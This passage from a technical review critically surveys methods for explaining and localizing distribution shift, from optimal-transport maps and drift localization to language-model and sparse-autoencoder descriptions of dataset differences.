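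These experiments do not show that a smaller k makes an explanation clearer to a reader. Kulinski and Inouye assume that moving ten features is at least as easy to understand as moving 100, and they leave tests with people outside the scope of their paper. For images, where individual features mean little, they show pairs of original and translated images instead of a simple map.

### A good overall map can fail a subgroup

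PercentExplained is computed over the whole dataset, so a map can score well overall but explain the shift poorly for some groups. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a subset of the census data, with low earners as the source and high earners as the target. The k-cluster map explained 87% of the shift overall but only 73.6% among women. One of its vectors subtracted 1 from the sex column, which turned a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one. In total, the map changed the sex of 24.5% of the source records, which makes it of little use to a policymaker who wants to know how low earners differ from high earners.

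Their repair divides both datasets into the same groups, such as men and women, and calculates PercentExplained within each group. It then looks for the map parameters θ that make the lowest of these scores as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_g\; \left[1-\frac{W^2\bigl(T_\theta(p_g),\,q_g\bigr)}{W^2(p_g,\,q_g)}\right],$$

where p_g and q_g are group g's source and target distributions. The map still has one vector per cluster, so it is no more complicated than before. In the census example, the score for women rose to 81.8%, while the overall score slipped from 87% to 86.6%. The new map changed education and age and left sex alone.

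The gains were less consistent in the main experiments. The table gives averages for k-cluster maps fitted with and without groups. A record "stays in its group" if the map doesn't move it to another group.

| Data | Fitting | Explained overall | Explained in worst group | Records that stay in their group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, low → high income | Ordinary | 24.9% | 6.1% | 84.7% |
| | Group-aware | 24.3% | 21.9% | 100% |
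| Breast tumours, benign → malignant | Ordinary | 85.4% | 53.3% | 58.5% |
| | Group-aware | 84.5% | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| CivilComments, toxic → non-toxic | Ordinary | 12.7% | 3.9% | 57.5% |
| | Group-aware | 6.2% | 6.2% | 61.8% |

On the census and tumour data, the worst-off group's score rose by 16 to 20 points, while the overall score fell by less than one point. On the comments, the overall score fell by half. Stein and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, but it is too large to justify a gain of about two points in the worst-off group, especially as that group's score varied by almost six points between runs. In an image test, the worst-off group's score remained negative even after the repair, which means the map still made that group less like its target than using no map.

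A more flexible map can still change many records implausibly, even when its PercentExplained is almost perfect. When Stein and colleagues let every comment move separately, the map explained 99.9% of the shift overall but only 74.7% in the worst group, and half of the comments ended up in the wrong group. Group-aware fitting raised the worst group's score to 94.6%, but about 39% of the comments still ended up in the wrong group.

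Stein and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the source data alter the explanation. In one census example, a slight perturbation changed a vector from "three years younger" to "six years younger and female to male". Group-aware fitting reduced this sensitivity by 42% on the tumour data and by 15% on the census data. In the worst of 100 random perturbations, however, the tumour explanation was less stable with group-aware fitting than with ordinary fitting. They attribute this to the choice of groups, to which the method is sensitive. The tumour groups were artificial, made by cutting the ratio of squared cell radius to cell area at its quartiles.

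Keeping people in their groups can also hide a real change. In the hospital, the share of B patients rose from 20% to 50%. A map that never changes a patient's group can match the target perfectly within each group and still leave the share of B patients at 20%. The group scores would not show this, because each compares only the patients within one group. An analyst who uses group-aware maps should report changes in group sizes separately.

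### Dividing the distance among features and records

A map can be complicated even when the question is simple, such as which features account for most of the movement. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, answer it by dividing the Wasserstein distance itself. They start from the *coupling* γ, a table in which γ_kl is the share of the data that optimal transport moves from source record k to target record l. For the ordinary distance W, the contributions of a pair of records and of feature i are

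$$R_{kl} = \frac{\gamma_{kl}\,\|x_k-y_l\|^2}{W}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k,l}\gamma_{kl}\,(x_{ki}-y_{li})^2.$$

Each set of contributions adds up to W. In the example with shifts of 3, 1 and 0.5, W is √10.25 = 3.20, and the features contribute 2.81, 0.31 and 0.08, the same shares as before (88%, 10% and 2%). The contributions are never negative, so the analyst has to go back to the paired records to see whether a feature went up or down.

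The method, called WaX, also covers other versions of the distance. For instance, raising the distances between records to a higher power before averaging them gives more weight to the few records that moved farthest. For these versions, WaX uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a technique for explaining neural networks that divides a network's output among its inputs by working backward through the layers. WaX treats the distance as a two-layer network. The first layer computes the distance between each pair of records, and the second combines these distances using the coupling, which stays fixed.

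Their first test asked whether the features that WaX ranks highest determine the distance. They added features in order of rank, measured the distance at each step, and subtracted the distance that remained when they deleted the same features. On six datasets and five versions of the distance, WaX scored highest or tied for highest in 29 of 30 cases. Its lead was small for the ordinary distance. Deleting one feature at a time and solving the transport problem again gave scores within 0.01 of WaX's on five of the six datasets, but took about 10 to 94 times as long. WaX's advantage over simpler methods was greater for versions of the distance that depend on a few extreme records.

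A high score on this test shows that WaX explains the distance correctly, but optimal transport may still have paired the wrong records. The second test therefore used known movements. Its data were measurements of air quality, household electricity and appliance use, recorded at least hourly. Records from one time of day formed the source, and records from one to six hours later formed the target. The true movement of a feature was its average squared change within the same day. The methods received source and target records from different days, so they could not look up the true pairs.

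The table gives the cosine similarity between each method's feature scores and the true scores, where 1 means identical proportions. Each range covers the six time gaps.

| Data | Same score for every feature | Difference in means | Weights of a linear domain classifier | WaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.83–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Electricity | 0.84–0.94 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.83–0.88 |
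| Appliances | 0.38–0.65 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.06–0.26 | 0.51–0.81 |

The first column is needed to judge the others, because an uninformed method scores almost 0.9 on the air-quality data. WaX did worse than that method at every time gap on the electricity data. A variant that pairs every source record equally with every target record did better than WaX there but worse on the appliances, and an analyst who doesn't know the true movement has no obvious way to choose between them. WaX was most convincing on the appliances and on tissue images recorded with two different stains, where its similarity to the truth was at least 0.99.

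The classifier did badly because the features that best separate two datasets are not always the ones that moved. In the earlier example of two correlated thermometers, only the indoor one developed a fault, but the best linear classifier gives the outdoor one a weight 0.8 times as large as the indoor one's, with the opposite sign. Optimal transport moves only the indoor reading, so the outdoor one contributes zero. Transport is therefore better for measuring how far each feature moved. A classifier is better at detecting a small but very regular change, which contributes little to the transport distance.

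Naumann and colleagues also split the distance among directions that combine several features. They tested this on measurements of abalone shellfish, arranged to look like one population measured a year apart. The k-cluster map separated the animals into groups but attributed similar mixtures of features to each. The directions separated growth in length, diameter and height from growth in weight. Biologists would expect this, since weight rises faster than length as an animal grows, but there was no known answer to compare it with. The researchers found that the contributions vary a great deal between resampled datasets when there are many features and few records. Repeating the analysis on resampled data shows an operator how much of a ranking is reliable.

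### When the shortest movement is the wrong one

All these methods assume that data move as little as possible. Suppose two cars pass each other on a two-lane road whose lanes are one unit apart. One starts at position 0 in the first lane and ends at position 3, while the other starts at position 3 in the second lane and ends at position 0. Given only photographs taken before and after, optimal transport would match the cars as if each had stayed at its position and changed lanes, because the total squared distance is then 2, compared with 18 for their actual movement.

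Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, correct such errors with a few movements that someone has actually tracked. They average the products of these displacements in a matrix Σ and replace the squared distance with

$$(x-y)^{\top}(I+\eta\Sigma)^{-1}(x-y),$$

where I is the identity matrix and η sets the influence of the tracked movements. This makes travel cheaper in the directions in which records have been seen to move. If the tracked cars all moved three units along the road, then with η = 1 a squared unit along the road costs a tenth of what it did. The true movement now costs 1.8 and the lane change still costs 2, so optimal transport pairs the cars correctly.

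The researchers report more accurate pairings on air-quality and appliance data and on artificial shapes that rotate, but they gave the method all the true pairs in those comparisons. They also report that a few well-chosen pairs improved the reconstruction of bird migration routes. Some operators can collect such pairs, for example by measuring the same parts on an old and a new machine. A hospital comparing last year's patients with this year's usually can't, because the two groups are mostly different people.

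## Which records and regions are affected

A transport map describes how the data moved as a whole, but many shifts affect only some of the records. An operator who knows which ones can keep using the old records from the unaffected part, and an analyst has to redo only the analyses that involve the affected part.

### When a record counts as affected

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, define affected records by when they were observed. If T is the time of observation, which can simply be "source" or "target", the affected values are

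$$L = \{x : P(T \mid X = x) \neq P(T)\}.$$

A value x is unaffected if records with that value are as likely to come from the target as records in general. When source and target are equally large, this means x is equally common in both.

Values that became rarer are therefore affected too. With 1,000 hospital patients from each period, 71% of the B patients are from the target and 62% of the A patients are from the source, so every patient counts as affected. This would be true even if a new clinic had sent in more B patients while the number of A patients stayed the same, because A's share of all patients would still have fallen. Calling a record affected means that such records became more or less common, not that anything happened to that patient.

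Hinder and colleagues note in their survey that in all practically relevant cases there is a unique smallest affected set, which is empty only if there is no drift. A shift therefore has a definite location, but that location can be almost the entire data space. For example, if a fault adds a little to every reading of a variable with a bell-shaped distribution, nearly every value becomes either more common or less common. Localization is more useful when a shift is confined to part of the data, such as when a new kind of defect appears on a production line and someone has to pick out the defective items.

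### Testing one region and then a hundred

Suppose the source and target are equally large, and one region of the data, such as the orders from one postcode, holds 20 source and 60 target records. Target records make up 75% of the region, compared with 50% overall. If the region were unaffected, its 80 records would behave like 80 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would then be about 0.000009, so the region has almost certainly changed.

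An operator who doesn't know where to look has to test many regions. At a threshold of 0.05, the test flags a region of 80 records if at least 50 come from one dataset. About 3% of unchanged regions meet this condition, so testing 100 of them produces about three false alarms. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0005, which raises the required number from 50 to 56. The region with 60 target records is still flagged.

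The correction has little effect here because the 100 regions contain 8,000 records. The table gives results for smaller regions in which a target record is again three times as likely as a source record.

| Records in the region | Records needed from one dataset | Chance of finding the change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 88% |
| 40 | 32 | 30% |
| 20 | 18 | 9% |
| 10 | Impossible | 0% |

If 1,000 records are split into 100 regions of ten, no region can pass the threshold of 0.0005, because even a region with ten target records and no source records has a p-value of 0.002. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient when many regions have changed, but if only one has, that region's p-value will usually have to pass the same threshold.

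### Ways of forming the regions

Most localization methods compare the mix of source and target records in small groups with the overall mix. They differ in how they form the groups.

A *kdq-tree* cuts the feature space in half along the first feature, then the second, and so on, and stops when a cell holds too few records. It then measures how much the source and target counts differ in each cell. The cuts don't depend on the time of observation and depend little on where the data lie. With 20 features, cutting each one once would produce about a million cells. Methods based on k-means use clusters as regions. The clusters follow the data more closely, but they don't depend on time either, so a change can be split between several clusters or diluted in a large one.

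*LDD-DIS* defines a region around each record as its k nearest neighbours. The record's score is the number of neighbours from its own dataset divided by the number from the other dataset, minus one, so an even mix scores near zero. A target record with 60 target and 20 source neighbours scores 60/20 − 1 = 2, and a source record in the same place scores 20/60 − 1 = −0.67. The method shuffles the source and target labels and recomputes the scores to find out how large a score can get by chance. Every feature counts towards the distance between records, so irrelevant features can hide the relevant ones.

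A decision tree trained to predict the time of observation can ignore irrelevant features, because it makes only the splits that separate source from target, and each leaf is a region. Model-based localization scores each record from 0 to 1 by the divergence between its predicted mix of source and target and the overall mix. A region with 75% target records scores 0.19.

As with feature selection, the analyst cannot test a region on the same records the tree used to choose it. Even if nothing has changed, a tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains records from only one dataset will make every leaf look like an extreme shift. The analyst can hold out half of the records for the test, but that halves the number available to test each region. In the table, going from 80 records to 40 cuts the chance of finding the change from 88% to 30%. Using fewer records to build the tree leaves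 more for testing, but the regions then fit the shift less well.

Hinder and colleagues compared three of these approaches on simulated points spread evenly over a square that shifted diagonally. Points were affected if they lay outside the overlap of the old and new squares. They scored each method by its *ROC-AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen affected point above a randomly chosen unaffected one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

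The kdq-trees did only slightly better than chance, and LDD-DIS rarely reached 0.6. Model-based localization with random forests did best and was nearly perfect with enough records. But the sides of the square lined up with the features, which suits trees because they split on one feature at a time. When the researchers rotated the data, the forest's performance fell sharply, and extra records then helped the forest only about as much as they helped LDD-DIS.

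This comparison gave each method the date of the shift. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the date, and a wrong estimate can make a test miss the change. If the change in the postcode example came halfway through the target period, the region would hold 20 source records and only about 40 target records. The p-value would rise to about 0.01, well above the corrected threshold. The survey therefore recommends finding the date with a good detector before localizing the shift. For changes without a single date, a *Kolmogorov tree* uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to choose splits that separate records with different observation times, so the analyst doesn't have to divide the data into source and target first.

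### Ranking records with conformal p-values

The 2026 method of Hinder and colleagues avoids testing each region separately. Like the conformal test of Wu and colleagues, it ranks each record's score among those of other records. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a *bootstrap sample*, which consists of as many records as the dataset contains, picked at random with replacement. On average this leaves out about 37% of the records, called the *out-of-bag* records.
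2. Train a classifier on the sample to predict whether a record is from the source or the target.
3. For each out-of-bag record i, compute one p-value for "source" and one for "target", using the other out-of-bag records for comparison.
4. Keep the smaller of the two p-values.
5. Repeat with new bootstrap samples, and give each record the median of the p-values it received.

If f(c | x) is the classifier's score for dataset c, the p-value in step 3 is

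$$p_c(x_i) = \frac{1 + \#\{k : y_k = c,\; f(c \mid x_k) \le f(c \mid x_i)\}}{1 + \#\{k : y_k = c\}},$$

where y_k is the dataset that record k came from. For example, say the classifier gives a record a 5% probability of being from the source. If only one of 22 other source records has a score that low, the p-value for "source" is 2/23 = 0.09. A small value means that the record does not look like source data, so the method can rule out the source period. An unaffected record should be plausible in both periods.

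The method uses the out-of-bag records only to rank a single score, so it needs fairly few of them, which leaves more records for training. It also works with any classifier that gives scores, including neural networks, because the classifier doesn't have to divide the data into regions.

However, the formula makes the p-values hard to use as a test. In the hospital, 20% of source patients are in group B. They all receive the same score, so the p-value for "source" in group B is about 0.20, however many patients the hospital has. Group A's smallest p-value is about 0.50. The method would therefore never flag either group at 0.05, even though an ordinary comparison of 200 source and 500 target patients in group B clearly shows the change. The method can rule out a period only for records that would be unusual in that period.

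Taking the smaller p-value also raises the number of false alarms. If nothing has changed, the records that look least like the source are those that look most like the target. A threshold of 0.05 then flags the lowest 5% in each ranking, or about 10% of all records in a single round. Taking the median over many rounds may reduce this, because classifiers trained on noise will often disagree, but the paper reports no false-alarm rates. With 60 records from each dataset, about 22 of each are out-of-bag, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04, which is too large to pass a threshold corrected for testing 120 records.

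### Results on images

Hinder and colleagues ran each experiment 500 times and compared ROC-AUC scores, which measure how well the method ranks records and don't depend on a threshold. Two of the datasets were Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and NINCO, which contains photographs. For each run they chose three classes of image at random. One appeared throughout, another only before the change, and the third only after it. Each run had 60 images from each period, and 10 of the 120 were affected.

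On both datasets, the conformal method with a small neural network ranked the images better than the older methods. The version with decision trees beat the older tree-based test on NINCO but did comparatively poorly on Fashion-MNIST.

The researchers also built a subtler test, the Fish-Head stream, from ten classes of photographs. In one class, which shows a kind of fish called tench, all the fish faced one way before the change and the other way after it. The other nine classes did not change. No method did better than chance on smaller samples, so the researchers increased the sample to 250 images from each period. Of these 500 images, 98 were affected, or about 20%, compared with 8% in the easier tests. A pretrained network had turned each image into a list of numbers, and a linear rule could separate the two directions and the other classes using those numbers, so the information was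 present but the methods needed more examples to find it.

On this stream, the conformal method did best with decision trees, and its neural-network version did worse than the older tree-based test. The tree version's median ROC-AUC leveled off at about 0.90, after more than 300 bootstrap rounds. At that value, about 40 of the 402 unaffected images rank above each affected image on average, so an operator checking from the top of the ranking would look at many unchanged images.

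An operator also has no list of affected records to help choose between the two versions. They could choose the classifier that best predicts the time of held-out records, since Hinder and colleagues point out that cross-validation can select the settings of such models. The conformal experiments don't test whether that choice would also give the best localization.

### Why localization needs more data than detection

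One changed region or feature is enough to raise an alarm, but a complete localization must list every changed region and no others. Suppose five regions have changed, each with 80 records, 75% of them from one dataset. Each region has an 88% chance of passing the corrected threshold. At least one will pass almost every time, but all five will pass only about half the time.

Ba measured this gap in a simulation with five categories. The method splits a test statistic for the whole distribution into one contribution per category, then lists the categories whose share is above a threshold, here 40%. Two categories had changed enough to belong on the list. The table uses Springer and Laio's measure of overlap, which is 1 when two lists are identical.

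| Records in each dataset | Exact list recovered | Average overlap with the true list |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 0.99 |

Ba writes that the overall test already rejects decisively at 500 records but does not report the detection rate at that size. A standard power calculation gives a rate of about 99%. An operator would then almost always receive a correct alarm, but the list of changed categories would be wrong about four times in ten.

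The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Ba also reports an average list of 2.4 categories at 500 records, which is impossible when no more than two shares can exceed 40%. The threshold also makes the task harder. If two shares are both above 40%, neither can be above 60%, so a modest random error can push one of them off the list.

The list can also omit categories that clearly changed. In Ba's example of a banking chatbot, balance questions rose from 25% to 33% of the total, while transfers, billing and "other" each fell by two or three percentage points. The method lists only balance questions, which contribute 61% of the statistic. This reasonably summarizes where most of the change lies, but four of the five categories are affected under Hinder and colleagues' definition.

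### A separate detector for each cluster

If the regions are fixed in advance, an operator can monitor each one separately. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) divides the records into clusters and monitors the model's errors in each with *ADWIN*, a detector that raises an alarm when the error rate differs too much between an earlier and a later stretch of data. An alarm in any cluster triggers an update of the whole model. Separate detectors could notice problems that a single detector misses, because a small region's errors might disappear in the overall average.

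The researchers tested this with 11 classifiers on three datasets, on income, wine quality and breast cancer. They turned each dataset into a stream by releasing its records one cluster at a time. The table below gives averages over ten of the classifiers. It leaves out the Aggregated Mondrian Forest because the researchers skipped some of its slowest runs, so its averages may not cover the same datasets.

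| Strategy | Average accuracy | Records used for updates |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.663 | 0 |
| Update after every batch | 0.751 | 12,493 |
| One detector for all errors | 0.692 | 1,206 |
| One detector per cluster | 0.692 | 4,207 |

Cabrera Martin and colleagues conclude that separate detectors consistently balance accuracy and resource use better. Their results support this only against updating after every batch, which used about three times as many records but was more accurate for nine of the ten classifiers. Separate detectors used 3.5 times as many records as a single detector for the same average accuracy. They were more accurate for seven classifiers and less accurate for three.

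Even those seven gains could come entirely from extra data rather than from monitoring the clusters separately. After an alarm, the cluster method updated the model on the current and previous batches, while the single-detector method used only the current batch. A fair test would give both methods the same records after each alarm.

Two other strategies were meant to test whether clusters work better than other ways of dividing up the monitoring. One assigned detectors to random sets of features and the other to fixed blocks. But every detector in both strategies received the errors from all the records, as the single detector did. Both strategies and the single detector have identical results for the ten classifiers in the table, so these results cannot show whether the clusters matter.

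The streams are also a poor test of whether separate detectors can find a local change. Each batch came from one cluster, so the whole input distribution changed whenever the stream moved to another cluster, while the relation between inputs and outcomes within each cluster stayed the same. The detectors' own clusters were based only on the first batch, and so on only one of the stream's clusters, so they may not match the stream's clusters. A more direct test would change the outcomes in one known region, leave the other regions alone, and count how often that region's detector raised an alarm.

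## Describing changes in images and text

An operator can act on a report that blood-pressure readings rose by five units, because people know what blood pressure is. The features of an image, however, are its pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and knowing that one rose by 12 doesn't explain what changed in the scene. Distances between pixel values can also be meaningless, as Kulinski and Inouye acknowledge. If a camera turns slightly, almost every pixel changes while the scene stays the same.

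Many methods therefore convert each image or text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar lists. This makes distances more meaningful, and a two-sample test on embeddings can detect a shift. But a single coordinate usually has no meaning that people can name, so reporting that coordinate 317 increased explains the shift no better than reporting that a pixel changed.

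Changes in word counts are easier to interpret than changes in pixels, but they miss tone, style and plot. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), who were judging sets of texts written by language models, had no shared measure of how much the texts varied. One asked whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. For such data, an explanation has to show examples or put the change into words.

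### The same picture in the target's style

An image-to-image translation model can show what a source image would look like if it came from the target distribution. It learns, without matched pairs, to make source images resemble target images while keeping as much of their content as possible. The model is a transport map too complicated to write down, so people study it by comparing original images with their translations.

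Kulinski and Inouye compared hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of over 400,000 image patches cut from tissue slides at five hospitals. They trained StarGAN, a model that takes an image and a hospital label and redraws the image in that hospital's style. Random slides from different hospitals had already suggested a difference in staining, the use of dyes to make cells visible, but those slides also showed different tissue. Each original and its redrawn version showed the same tissue in different colours. Each hospital had a characteristic level of staining, which was mostly light at hospital 1. They concluded that anyone training a model for use at a new hospital should vary the colours of the training images.

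They also trained a domain classifier on the slides and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a classifier's output. The highlighted regions were not actionable. This makes sense, since a stain colours the whole slide and such a map can only show where a difference is.

Translation works less well when the content changes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Kulinski and Inouye found that a model could fail to turn people wearing hats into bald people, because such models are biased towards changing style. They say this failure is difficult to diagnose. An operator who sees only colour differences in the pairs can't tell whether the content stayed the same or the model failed to change it.

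Like simpler transport maps, translation misrepresents a change in proportions. If slides with tumours became more common, a perfect translation model would have to add tumours to images of healthy tissue.

### Proposing differences and then scoring them

A sentence such as "more of the photographs show people" can describe a change in content or proportions. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) produces such sentences in two steps. A *proposer* generates candidate differences from a few samples, and a *verifier* checks each one on many more.

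Their proposer, GPT-3, accepted only a short prompt, so they gave it five texts from each dataset and had it complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. Five random texts may not show the difference, so they trained a domain classifier and drew some samples from the texts it classified most confidently. Repeating this with different samples produced 60 candidate descriptions.

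The verifier, a question-answering model, then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each dataset. For a description s, it estimated

$$\text{CA}(s) = P(\text{the target text fits } s \text{ better than the source text}),$$

which is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for one that separates the datasets perfectly. The system returned the five descriptions with the highest estimates.

The researchers tested it on 54 text-classification datasets for which people had already described one of the classes. They rated the best of the five descriptions for each dataset without knowing which version of the system had produced it.

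| System | Same meaning as the human description | Same or close meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 4 of 54 | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| With verifier | 11 | 17 (31%) |
| With verifier and a proposer trained for the task | 22 | 33 (61%) |
| Same, with the largest GPT-3 | 31 | 41 (76%) |

Some descriptions were better than the human ones. Researchers had long used one dataset to test whether a model can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them. For a dataset of spam messages, it reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave a spam classifier ten of their own messages with links. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links.

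*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to images with a system called VisDiff. A captioning model describes 20 images from each set, and the language model GPT-4 generates ten candidate differences from the captions. VisDiff does this three times, then scores how well each candidate fits every image in both sets using CLIP, a model that computes comparable embeddings for images and short texts. It ranks the candidates by how well their scores separate the two sets, measured by ROC-AUC.

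The main test used 150 pairs of image sets collected by web search, with 100 images in each set.

| Difficulty | Example | Score of first description | Best score among first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | Sushi topped with salmon or tuna | 61% | 80% |

GPT-4 graded the answers and gave half credit for partial matches, so the 61% is an average score, not the share of descriptions that were right. Its grades correlated with those of human annotators at 0.80. Without the scoring step, the results on the hard pairs fell to 54% and 68%.

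These figures come from 2022 and 2023 models, and newer models should do better. Changing the input can also help. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the individual captions with a graph summarizing each set and got better descriptions in five of six comparisons.

### Plausible descriptions that are false

A language model asked for ten differences between two datasets will normally list ten, even if the datasets don't differ. Suppose 30% of the images in each dataset show a dog. If we sample 20 images from each, there is about a 3% chance that the target sample has at least six more dog pictures than the source sample. Images have hundreds of such properties, so some will differ between the samples by chance, and the model's output will be worded as confidently for these as for real changes.

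Fresh data expose most of these errors. With 1,000 new images from each dataset, the two shares of dog pictures would rarely differ by more than four percentage points. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built this check into their evaluation. They divided each dataset into an exploration half, which the system could use, and a validation half, which it could not. The *validity* of a description h is

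$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A_{\text{val}}}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim B_{\text{val}}}[T(h,x)],$$

where A and B are the two datasets and T(h,x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. Three crowd workers judged each text, and because this was expensive, the researchers estimated V from a random sample of the validation half.

VisDiff has no such split, so its scoring step uses all the images, including those that suggested the description. This overlap hardly matters with 10,000 images, but in sets of 100, three random draws of 20 cover about half the set. VisDiff also keeps any proposal with a p-value below 0.05, so even on fresh data one or two of 30 meaningless proposals would typically pass. When Dunlap and colleagues mixed the two sets completely, so that no difference remained, accuracy fell to nearly zero, as it should. But accuracy only measures agreement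 with the original difference, not how many false descriptions the system returned.

One of VisDiff's best-known results shows how a description can mislead. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to reproduce it, on which models are 11% to 14% less accurate. VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". The researchers used records from Flickr, a different website, to analyse the upload dates, so the description is at best about style. They hypothesize that ImageNetV2's slightly later photographs reflect the rise of social media and that this may explain the lower accuracy.

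Their comparison of two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion is more convincing. From images made with one set of prompts, VisDiff generated the description that version 2 produced more vibrant colours. The description scored 0.72 on those images and almost as well, 0.70, on images from a second set of prompts. The researchers then measured the colours directly and found that version 2's average saturation was about 5% higher on the second set. VisDiff's output also mentioned frames and borders, and an edge detector found long white lines in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's. An operator can often use a description in the same way, to decide what to measure, and then measure it without a language model.

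A description of how two datasets differ can be true but irrelevant to the user's question. If someone asks how the writing differs between high-scoring and low-scoring essays, "achieves higher scores" is valid but useless. Zhong and colleagues therefore included the user's goal in the proposer's prompt. They tested this on 300 artificial problems in which the datasets differed in two ways, such as topic and language, and only one was relevant. Stating the goal made the system correct 12% more often. On 675 real problems, the system produced relevant proposals 31% more often when given the goal. The researchers warn that the system finds correlations rather than causes.

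### Differences the models cannot see

Fresh data do not correct a mistake the scoring model makes every time. CLIP is poor at recognizing position, so VisDiff tends to rank a description such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low, even if it is true. VisDiff can also rank a narrow description above a better general one, as when "images of seagulls in flight" scored higher than "birds in flight" for a set of flying birds. Similarly, the 2022 verifier checked for hyperlinks less reliably than a simple rule would have.

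Other differences are lost during captioning, before scoring. VisDiff's captions averaged 41 characters and did not mention whether cupcakes had buttercream or fondant icing, so GPT-4 could not propose that difference. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures, as in a proposal about the repeated use of the word "bonsai". Dunlap and colleagues suggest writing captioning prompts for each application.

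Their benchmark contains hardly any differences in position, size or image quality, so its scores are little evidence of how the method would handle a blurred lens or a badly aimed camera. These may be the most important changes for an operator, and simple measurements of sharpness and brightness would be a sensible addition.

Words can also mean different things to different readers. Zhong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive. A report that comments have become "more offensive" may therefore depend on which person or model judged them.

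### Counting concepts

An analyst can start with a list of concepts, instead of asking a language model for ideas, and count how often each one occurs. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compared human-written and machine-written texts on attributes such as formal language, neutral tone and technical references. A short list is easy to read, but it misses any change that its author did not expect.

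A *sparse autoencoder* provides a much longer list. It is a neural network that rewrites an internal representation x from another model as a list z, usually longer than x but with few non-zero entries, and then reconstructs x from z. One version, which *Position* (2025) describes in arguing for sparse autoencoders as a way to discover unknown patterns, minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

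where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term keeps most entries at zero. Since only a few entries are active for any one input, each tends to correspond to a recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares sets of texts using an autoencoder with 65,536 features. A language model processes each text, and the autoencoder records which features are active. The method then subtracts each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. Another language model has named each feature based on ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not.

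The five features with the largest differences scored 0.75 for agreement with the true difference on film descriptions with known genres, and 0.80 on answers written in different tones. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and 0.5 means a related one. Feature names can be obscure, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content", which was one of the top features for a change to a more organized tone.

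Jiang and colleagues then compared chatbots' answers to the same prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, answers increasingly mentioned trade-offs, and personalized offers to continue appeared from GPT-4.1 onwards. A language model checked each reported difference by reading the answers. Two methods that relied on language models alone found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much.

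*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli et al., 2026) applies the idea to images and looks for rare differences. In a typical test, both datasets contain pictures of dogs, but dogs with surfboards appear only in one and dogs with motorcycles only in the other. The surfboard and motorcycle pictures make up about 5% to 50% of the total. At 5%, a random sample of 20 pictures has a 36% chance of containing none of them, which is a problem for VisDiff.

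LatentDiff has two parts. The first compares how strongly each autoencoder feature responds to the images in each dataset, then uses a list of 20,000 common English words to name the features that differ most. The second trains a domain classifier on the embeddings, captions the ten most characteristic images from each dataset, and uses a language model to describe the difference. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the descriptions and those of the correct labels, over 90 pairs of datasets.

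| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.298 |
| LatentDiff, classifier and captions | 0.468 |
| LatentDiff, autoencoder features | 0.548 |
| LatentDiff, both | 0.678 |

The autoencoder version took 0.96 hours and VisDiff took 5.4. However, the measure probably favours the autoencoder version, because its feature names are one or two words long, like the correct labels, while the other methods write phrases. The comparison between VisDiff and the captioning version is fairer, because both describe captioned images. The main difference is that one chooses the images at random and the other uses a classifier.

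The measure can also be too strict. When one dataset had dogs with horses and the other had dogs with computers, LatentDiff output "pasture", which describes a real difference but scored only 0.58.

In a larger test, Flora and colleagues split more than a million ImageNet pictures in half and removed a different class from each half. The average similarity was 0.41. LatentDiff's answer for a missing class of buildings was "builder", which might lead an operator to look for construction workers. Operators can catch such errors quickly by looking at the pictures that most activate a feature.

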